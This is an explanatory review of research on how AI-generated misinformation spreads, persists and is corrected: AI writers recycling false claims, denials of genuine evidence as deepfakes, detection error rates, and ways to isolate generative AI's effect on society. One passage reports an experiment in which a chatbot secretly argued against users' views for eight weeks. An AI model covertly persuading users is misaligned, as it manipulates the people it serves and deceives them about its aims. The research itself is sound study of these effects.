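Websites increasingly publish AI-written articles, which other AI systems find and use. An error can therefore reappear in AI answers after its original source is gone. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) tested part of this loop with twelve facts and four language models (GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi). For each fact, Liu prepared a false version that changed one detail. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in 2015, and the false version moved it to Houston.

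For each fact and model, two AI writers produced short articles over five rounds:

1. In every round, each writer received a packet of twelve texts. Six gave the false version and two gave the correct one. The other four held background material and earlier articles.
2. From the third round, Liu split the process into two branches. In one, two of the twelve texts were the articles from the previous round. In the other, outside texts of matched length took their place, three quarters of them giving the false version.
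3. Liu compared the articles from the fifth round, 96 in each branch.

The instructions were to write an article for a general audience and did not include checking facts. Because most of the material was false, errors were bound to be common in both branches. The experiment tests what changes when AI-written articles replace some of the outside texts.

Liu recorded four main outcomes. **Presence** means the complete false claim appears anywhere in the article. **Rejection** means the article explicitly dismisses it. **Unrejected presence** means the claim appears and the article doesn't dismiss it. **Endorsement** means the article itself presents the claim as true. For example, an article might state that most posts place the briefing in Houston while others place it in Washington. This counts as unrejected presence but not endorsement.

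| Outcome in the fifth round | Outside texts | AI articles fed back | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 85 of 96 | 92 of 96 | +7.29 | 2.08 to 13.54 |
| Unrejected presence | 70 of 96 | 74 of 96 | +4.17 | −4.17 to 11.46 |
| Endorsement | 22 of 96 | 14 of 96 | −8.33 | −22.92 to 6.25 |
| Rejection | 15 of 96 | 18 of 96 | +3.12 | −3.12 to 10.42 |

Feeding AI articles back made the false claims more common, but the articles treated them more cautiously. Measuring only endorsement would therefore make the error seem to be receding, even though the next writer was more likely to receive it in full. Of the three groups defined earlier, repeats rose from 70 to 74 and rejections from 15 to 18, while articles that left out the complete claim fell from 11 to 4.

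Only the increase in presence is statistically clear, and it comes almost entirely from one model. The number of Kimi's articles containing the complete false claim rose from 17 to 23 out of 24, while the total for the other three models, which had almost no room to rise, went from 68 to 69 out of 72. The fall in endorsement could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. AI models scored the articles, though a second model that scored the same articles found changes in the same direction.

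In another experiment, Liu tried to stop the loop by removing the false detail from the articles that came back. In one article, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location", and the rest of the text stayed the same. Two of the models then wrote new articles from the edited and unedited versions. Of the 48 articles written from the unedited versions, 35 repeated a false claim without rejecting it, compared with 36 of the 48 written from the edited versions. In a second run, the count was 36 for both.

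The edit changed so little because the writers still had the false version from other texts. It affected at most two of the twelve texts in a packet, and six others still named Houston. Fewer than half of the returned articles were edited, since many didn't meet Liu's conditions for an edit. One writer whose returned articles no longer mentioned Houston still wrote that most posts placed the event there. In one extra case outside the main twelve facts, a false quotation disappeared from one model's articles in both runs after the edit, so removing a detail can sometimes work. The main result shows only that correcting one copy achieves little while several others stay in circulation. Retracted findings on Wikipedia pose a similar problem.

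*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation with a different design. Six AI agents were connected in a network and shared a simulated web. One agent promoted an invented claim, and the other five could search, remember, exchange messages and publish articles. After five rounds, the first agent stopped promoting the claim, but its articles stayed online. Five rounds later, the share of agents accepting the claim had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility tested, in both of the small models used.

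Yu and colleagues added corrections after the promoter stopped. With no correction, 84.4% of the agents accepted the claim at the end. Adding refutations to the simulated web reduced this to 57.1%, and sending a correction directly to every agent reduced it to 27.8%. The direct message did better, probably because it reached agents whose searches would not have found a refutation. But more than a quarter still accepted the claim after five rounds of corrections. A round has no fixed length in days, so these results can't be converted into a recovery time for real chatbots.

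## Belief in true information: telling recovery from general distrust

Belief in a false claim can fall because people have learned that it is false, or because they now believe less of everything. Only learning counts as recovery. Someone too wary to accept any video will reject a genuine confession as well as a faked one. A survey that covers only false claims can't distinguish learning from general distrust. NewsGuard's *Reality Gap Index*, for example, includes no true claims, so its results would improve if Americans stopped believing the news altogether.

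### Discernment, sensitivity and bias

The remedy is to ask about true items as well. Discernment is the difference between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. Suppose a survey covers both kinds, and belief then changes in one of two ways:

| | Before | After general distrust | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in true items | 70% | 55% | 70% |
| Belief in false items | 40% | 25% | 25% |
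| Discernment | 30 points | 30 points | 45 points |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Bias (c) | −0.14 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Belief in the false items falls by 15 points under both recovery and general distrust. Under general distrust, belief in the true items also falls by 15 points, so discernment doesn't change.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. Sensitivity is how well people tell true items from false ones. Bias is how inclined they are to answer "false" whatever the item. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the formulas:

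d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of true items people believe, and F is the share of false items they believe. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The bias, c, is positive when people lean towards disbelief. General distrust hardly changes sensitivity but moves the bias from −0.14 to 0.27. Recovery raises sensitivity by about half. It also raises the bias a little, because people reject more items overall. A rise in bias is therefore a bad sign only when sensitivity stays flat.

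Discernment can rise because people have become stricter about what they believe, even if they are no better at telling true from false. Suppose belief in true items falls from 90% to 70% and belief in false items from 60% to 30%. Discernment rises from 30 points to 40, but sensitivity barely changes, from 1.03 to 1.05.

The problem is worse when people rate items on a scale, as Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) show in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*. They modelled people who rate news from 1 to 7 with a constant ability to tell true from false. On average, true items scored 1.00 points higher than false ones when these people used the whole scale evenly, 1.18 points higher when they became stricter, and 2.18 points higher when they mostly chose 1 or 7.

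Higham and colleagues recommend a measure called the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. They used it to reanalyse a test of *Bad News*, an online game meant to protect players against fake news. The original analysis found that ratings of fake posts fell more than ratings of true ones, which suggested better discernment. But the area under the curve was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 1,216 players had, however, clearly become more inclined to answer "fake".

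An average for the whole population can also hide opposite changes. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, describe "myside bias", the tendency to accept items that suit one's views more readily than items that don't. If a correction made Democrats doubt everything favourable to Republicans, and Republicans doubt everything favourable to Democrats, the average bias might barely change. A survey therefore needs true and false items that favour each side, with separate results for each side.

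### Whether corrections lower belief in true news

People already err on the side of doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 effects from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, a difference of 1.12 standard deviations. But they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. There is therefore more to gain from getting people to accept true news than from getting them to reject more false news.

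The most direct evidence on whether efforts against misinformation make this worse comes from survey experiments in 2022 with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw two mock Facebook posts containing one of six kinds of message, or was in a control group. Everyone then rated three true claims and two invented false ones on a four-point scale. The American results were:

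| Message | Change in belief in false claims | Change in belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stresses who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check that stresses the claim itself | −0.37 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | no clear change | −0.10 |
| News about misinformation, without context | −0.14 | −0.13 |
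| News about misinformation that adds how rare it is | −0.27 | −0.13 |

The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims at least three times as much as belief in true ones, and they were the only messages that improved discernment. News about misinformation that gave no context lowered belief in true and false claims almost equally, which is the pattern of general distrust. In Poland, no message improved discernment, and news without context made it worse. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was statistically significant.

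These results are a reason to be careful with alarming coverage, but they don't show lasting damage. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, the effects on both true and false claims had disappeared. Most of the messages also left trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions unchanged. The discernment scores were differences between average ratings, so the criticism by Higham and colleagues applies to them too. Each participant rated only three true claims and two false ones, which gives six true–false pairs, too few to estimate one person's sensitivity precisely.

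Researchers have disagreed more sharply about "inoculation", which teaches people manipulation techniques before they meet them. As Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argued in 2023 that inoculation made people more sceptical of all news without improving their ability to tell true from false. A later reanalysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 people, also using signal detection theory, found that games and videos both improved this ability and that neither made people more sceptical of news in general. The later analysis covers more data and is probably the better guide to the average effect, but the *Bad News* result still shows why each new programme needs its own test with true items.

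### General warnings about deepfakes

Unlike a warning that a particular video is fake, a general warning that deepfakes exist gives viewers no information about the video they are watching. It can improve sensitivity only if it makes them look more carefully and looking carefully helps them tell real videos from fake ones. Otherwise it just makes them less willing to believe any video, including real ones.

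Looking carefully may not help much. In Pavão's test, people sorted AI-generated and real pictures correctly 54% of the time. If they erred equally in both directions, they accepted 54% of the real pictures and 46% of the fakes, a sensitivity of 0.20. If a warning then made people stricter but no better at telling the two apart, and belief in fakes fell to 30%, belief in real pictures would fall to about 37%, a slightly larger drop.

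In an experiment with 1,305 people, general warnings about misinformation appeared to make accurate news less credible. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites work by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow to support the concern that once deepfakes make people doubt what they see and hear, they will distrust authentic content too. A test of a deepfake warning has to include genuine videos as well as fakes, because if every video were fake, blanket disbelief would look like success.

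### The liar's dividend

General distrust can benefit people who are guilty of misconduct. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake.

Schiff and colleagues tested whether this works in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two experiments, some participants watched a video of it and others read a transcript. In the other three, all participants read a text. In four of the five experiments, the politician then either did not respond or claimed that the story was false or the video was a deepfake. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political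 opponents.

| Increase in support for the politician, in standard deviations | "Nobody can know what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | no clear effect | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of those who read the text and saw no response opposed the politician. The false claims reduced opposition to between 32% and 34%, and had this effect on supporters of both parties, including the politician's opponents.

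Denials seem to have undermined true stories less when the evidence was video rather than text, but the denials were also worded differently. Politicians in the video condition claimed that somebody had made a deepfake, while those in the text condition only denied a story, which may be easier to believe. Denials had a clear effect on video only in the later experiment, when 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%. But that experiment also took place just after an election, when party loyalties were stronger. All five experiments predate the spread of convincing, easily made AI video, so video's advantage may since have shrunk.

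The effect on factual belief is less certain than the effect on support. In the fifth experiment, which asked about belief most directly, 44% of people who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of people who saw a false claim of misinformation. Earlier experiments with vaguer questions found no clear change in belief. People may also forgive a politician who fights back even if they still think the story is true.

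How much AI adds to the dividend is also uncertain. In the third experiment, calling a story misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with apologising. It beat a simple denial by only 0.06, which could be due to chance. Politicians were denying true stories long before deepfakes, and this experiment doesn't show that they gain more from it now. In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the gains, so the speed of the fact-check matters.

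### Counting false denials and timing their resolution

A register of denials would show how often people try this and how long they benefit. It would list every public statement in which an identifiable person calls a particular recording, picture or document about them fake. Each entry would include when the item appeared, when the person denied it, and whether investigators found it genuine, found it fake or reached no verdict.

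The time to resolution runs from the denial until a competent party shows whether the item is genuine. Suppose a recording appears on 1 June, its subject calls it a deepfake on 3 June, and experts authenticate it on 17 June. The time to authentication is 16 days, but the time to resolution is 14 days because the false denial could not mislead anyone before 3 June. Denials still unresolved are right-censored and belong in the same Kaplan–Meier calculation as other open items.

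Suppose the register contains 40 denials after a year. Investigators have found 18 of the items fake and 10 genuine, and 12 remain open. So 10 of the 28 resolved denials (36%) were false. The share for all 40 lies between 25% and 55%, depending on how the open cases turn out. That share is probably above 36%, because proving an item genuine is often harder than exposing a fake, so the open cases are likely to include many genuine items.

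False denials may increase because there are more recordings to deny, rather than because denial has become more rewarding, so the register should also count damaging recordings whose subjects did not call them fake. A survey could measure the harm by comparing belief in the genuine recording among people who heard the denial and people who did not, before and after the resolution.

False accusations by ordinary users need a separate count. Ching and colleagues describe a study of Twitter discussions about Russia's war in Ukraine, in which Twomey and colleagues found that the most common deepfake-related misinformation was users calling real media deepfakes. These users may not be trying to escape blame, and a register limited to denials by the people shown in the media would miss their accusations.

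### When more scepticism is justified

One objection to treating distrust as damage is that people ought to become more sceptical when fakes become common. Whether they should depends on what share of the items they see is fake. In the opening example, general distrust caused 15 in 100 people to reject a true item they would have believed, and saved 15 in 100 from believing a false one. The share of all judgements that are wrong then changes as follows:

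| Share of items that are fake | Wrong before | Wrong after general distrust |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 44% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 40% |
| 50% | 35% | 35% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 30% |

More scepticism reduces errors only if more than half of the items are fake. The general rule is:

Break-even share of fakes = T / (T + k × F)

Here T is the fall in belief in true items, F is the fall in belief in false items, and k is how many times worse it is to believe a fake than to reject a truth. If believing a fake is four times as bad, the break-even share in the example drops from 50% to 20%. That weighting could be reasonable for a phone call asking for money, where briefly doubting a genuine caller does little harm.

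Applying the rule to the American survey results with equal weights gives a break-even share of about 23% for fact-checks that stress who made the claim, and 47% for news about misinformation without context. These figures are rough because they treat points on a rating scale as shares of people.

As Hubeny and colleagues note, most of the information people encounter is true, so broad distrust of news is usually a mistake. Experiments can make such distrust look justified because so many of their items are false. Two of the five claims in the three-country experiments were false, as were seven of the nine posts in the *Bad News* test. A person who rejected everything would have judged about 78% of those posts correctly, but would misjudge most of the news on an ordinary day.

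The share of fakes also varies greatly between settings. Schiff and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter of tweets during the 2016 US presidential election were fake or misleading. Among sensational videos from unknown accounts, the share could be well above half. A person can sensibly distrust those videos and still trust an established newspaper, so a study needs to estimate the share separately for each kind of source.

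Ferrara takes the objection further, arguing that societies may rationally discount digital evidence altogether. Suppose, for example, that a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that an official took a bribe. A real video of the bribe would surface in 20% of cases where the official was guilty, and a fake one would surface in 1% of cases where the official was innocent. Seeing a video should then raise the viewer's estimate to 69%. If cheap AI tools raise the rate of fakes from 1% to 5%, the estimate should rise to only 31%.

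Viewers' scepticism about a genuine video can be justified and still be a loss to the shared factual record, because genuine videos now provide much weaker evidence than they used to. Belief in false items may return to its old level while true items remain harder to establish. A study that treats the lower belief in true items as the new baseline would miss this loss.

People can avoid this trade-off if they have better information about individual items. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* reports an experiment in which credibility badges on sources lowered belief in false claims and raised belief in true ones. Belief in true claims rose by 0.29 standard deviations with the badges alone, and by 0.65 when participants also received a message about social norms.

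## Separating the effect of generative AI from other causes

Suppose the average correction latency on a platform rises from 15 hours one year to 20 hours the next. An evaluator might conclude that recovery has slowed and that generative AI slowed it. That conclusion needs four premises:

- The evaluator sampled incidents in the same way in both years.
- The evaluator knows which incidents involved AI.
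- Other influences on correction stayed the same, or the evaluator can allow for them.
- A credible comparison shows what would have happened without AI.

A change in sampling could produce the whole five-hour rise. If half of the first year's posts are easy cases that take 5 hours to correct and half are hard ones that take 25, the average is 15 hours. If easy cases make up only a quarter of the next year's sample, the average is 20 hours, although neither kind of post takes longer to correct than before.

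Community Notes data can have this problem. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X has allowed AI note writers since July 2025, and they can work on a post only after enough users have flagged it. The posts with notes in 2026 were therefore selected by a partly different rule from those in 2024. Deletions add to the problem, because a researcher who collects several years of posts at once will find more of the older ones missing.

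### What corrected posts show about AI-made falsehoods

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) compared AI-made misleading posts on X with other misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025. The current version covers 82,076 posts (an earlier version covered 91,452), each with a Community Note that raters found helpful. Based on the notes, a language model classified 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) as AI-made.

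| | AI-made posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| Average followers of the author | 596,041 | 881,884 |
| Average age of the account | 6.9 years | 8.3 years |

AI-made posts got 40% more views, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes on average. After the researchers adjusted for topic, tone, type of media, the author's following and other factors, the gap shrank to 12% for views and 19% for likes, but barely changed for reposts, at 16%. About two thirds of the extra views were therefore associated with the subject, format and author of the posts rather than with the use of AI itself.

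The accounts behind AI-made posts were small only by comparison. A few huge accounts probably dominate both averages, so neither describes a typical account. The believability ratings also need care, because they came from a language model that had been told X's users had flagged every post as misleading.

Every post in the sample had a visible correction, so the data can't show how often AI-made posts go uncorrected, and 7.3% is not the AI share of all misinformation on X. The AI fakes in the sample are probably also less convincing than AI fakes in general. Suppose 500 fakes are obvious and 500 are convincing, and that 40% of the obvious ones and 5% of the convincing ones receive a helpful note. The sample would then contain 200 obvious fakes and 25 convincing ones, so 89% of the sampled fakes would be obvious, compared with 50% of all fakes.

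### Identifying AI involvement

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) presents a larger dataset of about 150,000 notes paired with posts containing pictures or video. It uses keywords and an AI model to sort the posts into three groups: miscaptioned (real media with a false description), edited and AI-generated. About 40% of the notes on AI-generated images never mentioned AI.

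Drolsbach and colleagues relied on the text of the notes, so they may have missed many AI-made posts. If they missed 40% of them, the true number would be about 10,000, or 12% of their sample. This is a rough upper estimate, because a language model can sometimes infer AI involvement from a note that doesn't mention it.

Detection software doesn't solve the problem of separating AI's effect from other causes, because its error rates change over time. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six tools on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-made. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. The detection rate of Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, fell from 82% to 62%. The false alarm rate on real images stayed fairly steady, at about 30% for RINE.

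These errors can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose an evaluator uses RINE to track the AI share of misleading images, and the true share rises from 20% to 40% between early 2023 and late 2025. The detector would flag 39% of the images at the start and 34% at the end, so the AI share would appear to have fallen.

Human-written notes are also partly affected by this problem, because contributors often cite an answer from Grok as evidence that an image is synthetic. In the same test, a version of Grok correctly flagged 52% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 21% of the real ones.

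### Other causes and their dates

Several other changes since 2021 could have affected recovery or its measurement. *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review for the UK's Government Office for Science, reports that false stories now cover more topics at once and that researchers have less access to platforms' data. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers in which the typical publisher's traffic from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025 was 10% lower than a year earlier.

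| Change | Date | Possible effect on measured recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The number of topics in false stories each month nearly doubles | June 2021 to January 2026 | Fact-checkers divide their time among more subjects |
| Meta ends third-party fact-checking in the United States | 2025 | Fewer professional corrections on Facebook and Instagram |
| News publishers lose search traffic | Mid-2025 | Less money for reporters who check claims |
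| X admits AI note writers | July 2025 | More notes, on a different selection of posts |
| X pilots a new way to combine ratings | November 2025 | Possibly faster approval of notes |
| Platforms restrict researchers' access to data | Gradual | Later estimates cover fewer posts or platforms |

Meta's decision is an ordinary confounder because it could slow correction in the same years that AI-made fakes become common, without AI causing the slowdown. Newsroom cuts are harder to classify. If AI search summaries take readers away from publishers, and publishers respond by cutting staff, the slower fact-checking that follows is partly an effect of generative AI. An evaluator who holds newsroom size constant would leave that part of the effect out of the estimate.

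AI can also speed up correction, for example by drafting notes. Suppose the five-hour rise has four causes. AI-made fakes are harder to check, which adds 4 hours. Newsroom cuts due to AI summaries add 2 hours and Meta's decision adds another 2, while AI note writers save 3. AI-made fakes then slowed correction by 4 hours, but generative AI as a whole slowed it by 3 (4 + 2 − 3). Both figures are correct, so an evaluator has to state which effect the study measures.

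### Comparing AI-made items with others

The simplest way to isolate the effect of generative AI is to compare AI-made incidents with other incidents of the same date, topic and audience. Platform-wide changes, such as a new rating system, then affect both groups. Chrysidis and colleagues did not match posts individually, but comparing their three groups gives a first indication of the effect.

| Type of post | Median hours until someone writes a note | Share of posts where a note gets a verdict |
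|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned image | 9.4 | 28.4% |
| Edited image | 8.5 | 30.4% |
| AI-generated image | 11.7 | 30.5% |
| Miscaptioned video | 9.1 | 29.5% |
| Edited video | 9.8 | 29.9% |
| AI-generated video | 11.3 | 36.2% |

Contributors took about two hours longer to write the first note on AI-made posts, but raters were more likely to reach a verdict, especially on videos. The researchers suggest that visible flaws and standard checking tools make it easier for raters to agree. These figures do not measure the full correction latency, because they leave out the time from the first note until a note becomes visible.

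A two-hour delay alone could explain little of the rise from 15 to 20 hours. Even if the AI-made share of posts rose from zero to 30%, the average would increase by only about 0.6 hours.

But this comparison misses any harm that AI-made posts do to the correction of other posts. If AI fakes take up volunteers' time, corrections of miscaptioned photographs slow down as well. Suppose AI fakes overload the volunteers, and this alone raises the correction time for both kinds of post from 15 hours to 20. The difference between the two groups would still be zero, so the comparison would miss the five-hour delay.

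Researchers can match items perfectly in an experiment, but they have to ask a narrower question. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments in which a total of 1,223 people read a misleading article written by AI. The article influenced their reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI. Because AI wrote the article in both conditions, this comparison isolates the effect of the label and can't show whether AI writes more persuasive falsehoods than people do.

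### Product launches

Chrysidis and colleagues found that the number of notes on AI-generated media often jumped after the release of a new image or video generator. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) shows that treating such a release as an experiment and comparing the months before and after can be misleading.

One study compared posting in Reddit's advice and hobby communities before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had an effect. Some of these placebo dates showed apparent effects as large as the 8% to 25% declines that other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. After the real launch, posts in communities for casual questions fell by 18.3% relative to hobby communities (p = 0.002), but the casual-question communities had already been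 shrinking by about 18% a year. A study of correction latency should run the same check before attributing a slowdown to a launch.

Staggered launches offer a better comparison, because a product reaches some places before others. Researchers can then subtract the change that happened anyway:

Estimated effect = change where the product launched − change where it did not

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this method on Google's AI Overviews, which became standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. They compared search traffic to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the German and, separately, the French versions of the same articles. English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United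 States, so if the whole loss occurred there, American search traffic fell by roughly 12% to 14%.

The method assumes that the English and German figures would have moved together without AI Overviews. They moved together in the five months before the launch, which supports the assumption but can't prove it for the months after.

Few new comparisons of this kind are still possible, because AI Overviews spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 by 2025, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. But Wikipedia's page histories from 2024 still exist, so an evaluator could test whether errors began to last longer on English Wikipedia than on German Wikipedia after May 2024, perhaps because fewer readers were there to notice them.

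Another comparison comes from Google's rules, which let AI Overviews draw on Reddit's general communities but not on those marked as adult. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) used the adult communities as the comparison group. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, AI Overviews raised comments in the general communities by 12%. Google's later conversational AI Mode largely removed the gains in discussions of opinions and experiences, so even a sound estimate may hold for only one version of a product.

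Staggered launches are useful for isolating the effects of products that affect the people who use them, such as search summaries. They are much less useful for image and video generators, because people everywhere can see a fake made in a country that has the generator.

### Bans and outages

Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, while similar countries still had access. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, and acknowledged that differences between the groups of users could bias the result.

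Many Italians also got round the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) estimates that Google searches about VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, were 20.6 percentage points higher than expected over the following working week. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) attributes the brevity of the fall in output to such workarounds. A study that assumed all Italians had lost access would underestimate ChatGPT's effect on them.

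Communities that ban AI are a weaker comparison because they choose to ban it. Eighteen Stack Exchange question-and-answer communities prohibited AI-generated answers within four months of ChatGPT's release, according to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning AI-generated Content* (2026). They cited concerns such as reliability and plagiarism, so they may already have differed from communities that didn't ban AI.

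An outage can separate the effect of generative AI from other causes when its timing is unrelated to the outcome. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to help separate a decline in the quality of posts from the network's normal development. An outage of a major chatbot or image generator could similarly show how quickly the rate of new AI-made posts falls.

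The 44-hour outage would reveal much less about recovery. Existing fakes would stay online, and because a note typically takes about 15 hours to become visible, many corrections of posts made during the outage would appear after the service returned. Fact-checkers would also lose their AI tools, so any change in correction speed would reflect both the drop in new fakes and the loss of help in correcting them.

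### Giving people a chatbot at random

Random assignment removes the differences between people who choose to use AI and people who don't. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) assigned people to research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine, and measured their belief in misinformation before and after. Knowledge improved about equally in the two groups.

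A longer experiment shows why a chatbot's effect in one conversation can differ greatly from its effect in normal use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gave some of its 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and gave others an ordinary chatbot. Few users raise any given political topic, and the secret persuasion had little effect. For example, if a conversation moved opinion by 10 points but only 3% of users had one, the average effect across all users would be 0.3 points.

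Randomly assigning access to a chatbot can measure its effect on the people who use it, but the comparison group still reads the same shared factual record. If AI errors enter news articles that everyone reads, and false belief rises from 5% to 20% in both groups, the experiment will show no effect. Randomising whole schools or towns would capture the effect of errors that people pass on locally, but not of errors spread through national media.

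### Whether fears about AI misinformation are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were overblown. They answered three common arguments:

- **Quantity.** AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce, but there was already far more of it than people wanted. Demand and attention limit how much they consume, and a small group of very active users accounts for most of it.
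- **Quality.** Photoshop already allowed convincing fakes, and crude ones often served just as well. Most people rely on mainstream news and would seldom see the improved fakes. Reliable content is also so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance.
- **Personalisation.** AI does not make it cheaper to reach people, and political messages tailored to individuals have small effects.

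The essay relied mainly on evidence from wealthy democracies and acknowledged that the effects could be worse elsewhere. Simon and Altay (2025) restated the case in *Don't Panic (Yet)* after the 2024 elections, where they found that politicians' willingness to mislead had mattered far more than AI.

Critics dispute the wider view of misinformation behind this argument. *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2025) rejects the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence. *Misinformation is a symptom* (Altay and Mercier, 2026) replies that misinformation mostly reflects deeper problems such as polarisation and mistrust. *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (Tay, van der Linden and colleagues, 2026) argues that misinformation also worsens the mistrust that makes people receptive to it. If this is right, a study that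 adjusts for mistrust would remove part of misinformation's effect, just as adjusting for newsroom size would remove part of AI's.

The evidence on quantity is mixed. AI-made posts are increasing on X, but miscaptioned media still made up 60% of the image cases and 76% of the video cases that Chrysidis and colleagues collected. Simon and Altay saw no clear reason why AI content should outperform other content, yet AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of misleading image posts as among all misleading image posts, and the equivalent figure for videos was 1.25. This shows that AI fakes compete well with other fakes for attention, but it doesn't refute the quantity argument, which denies that people now see more misinformation in total.

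Even if total consumption of fakes stays flat, a larger supply could still slow recovery, because fact-checkers have to look at a suspicious item before they know whether it matters, while readers can ignore fakes that don't interest them. The 2023 argument was about what people see and believe, and largely didn't address the workload of the people who correct the record.

The results from Drolsbach and colleagues fit the essay's case about quality fairly well. AI-made posts were less believable than other misleading posts, and more believable posts did not get more likes or views. But the sample leaves out fakes that nobody recognised, and it ends in January 2025, before the release of video generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The falling detection rates suggest that later fakes are harder to spot.

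The eight-week experiment is good evidence for the essay's scepticism about personalised persuasion, at least on one policy. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that personalisation can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Neither result covers misinformation that does harm without persuading anyone. *Misinformation as strategy* (Ecker, Spearing and colleagues, 2026) describes the growing use of misinformation to make people unsure what is true, an effect that a study measuring only changes in political opinion would miss.

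The essay is weakest on a fourth argument, that AI systems may produce false information unintentionally, which it mentioned but did not examine in detail. Simon, Altay and Mercier saw no clear way for such mistakes to spread from well-intentioned users and create a significant risk for society. Scientific publishing has since provided one, as most of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues traced from biology preprints remained in the published journal versions. Public demand for misinformation did little to limit these errors, because the researchers who introduced them were mostly looking for real sources.

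## Which measures could serve as a society-wide evaluation of generative AI

A societal-level evaluation measures the effects of deployed AI on a population or institution, such as how long voters go on believing a forged recording. It differs from developers' usual tests, which give a model tasks and score its answers. Few studies have attempted a societal-level evaluation. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies, for example of whether people could recognise AI-made content. Two of the other publications suggested ways to measure effects on society, such as tracking trust over time.

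### Proposals without data

Ferrara proposes five measures of how well a community maintains a shared view of reality:

- **Authenticity coverage:** the share of widely seen media that carries verifiable provenance.
- **Correction latency:** in Ferrara's broader sense, the time until a community agrees on whether an item is authentic.
- **Manipulation susceptibility:** how much people's engagement, beliefs or behaviour change in controlled tests with synthetic content.
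- **Verification load:** the effort that authentication takes, including the burden on honest people whose genuine material comes under suspicion.
- **Attribution stability:** how reliably people can trace content to its source as adversaries adapt.

The paper has no data for any of these measures. Its version of correction latency is also flawed because it depends on a community reaching agreement. Community Notes raters did not agree in the Los Angeles vote count case, so the correction would count as pending long after officials had established the facts. The measure would also assign a short latency to a community that quickly agreed on the wrong answer.

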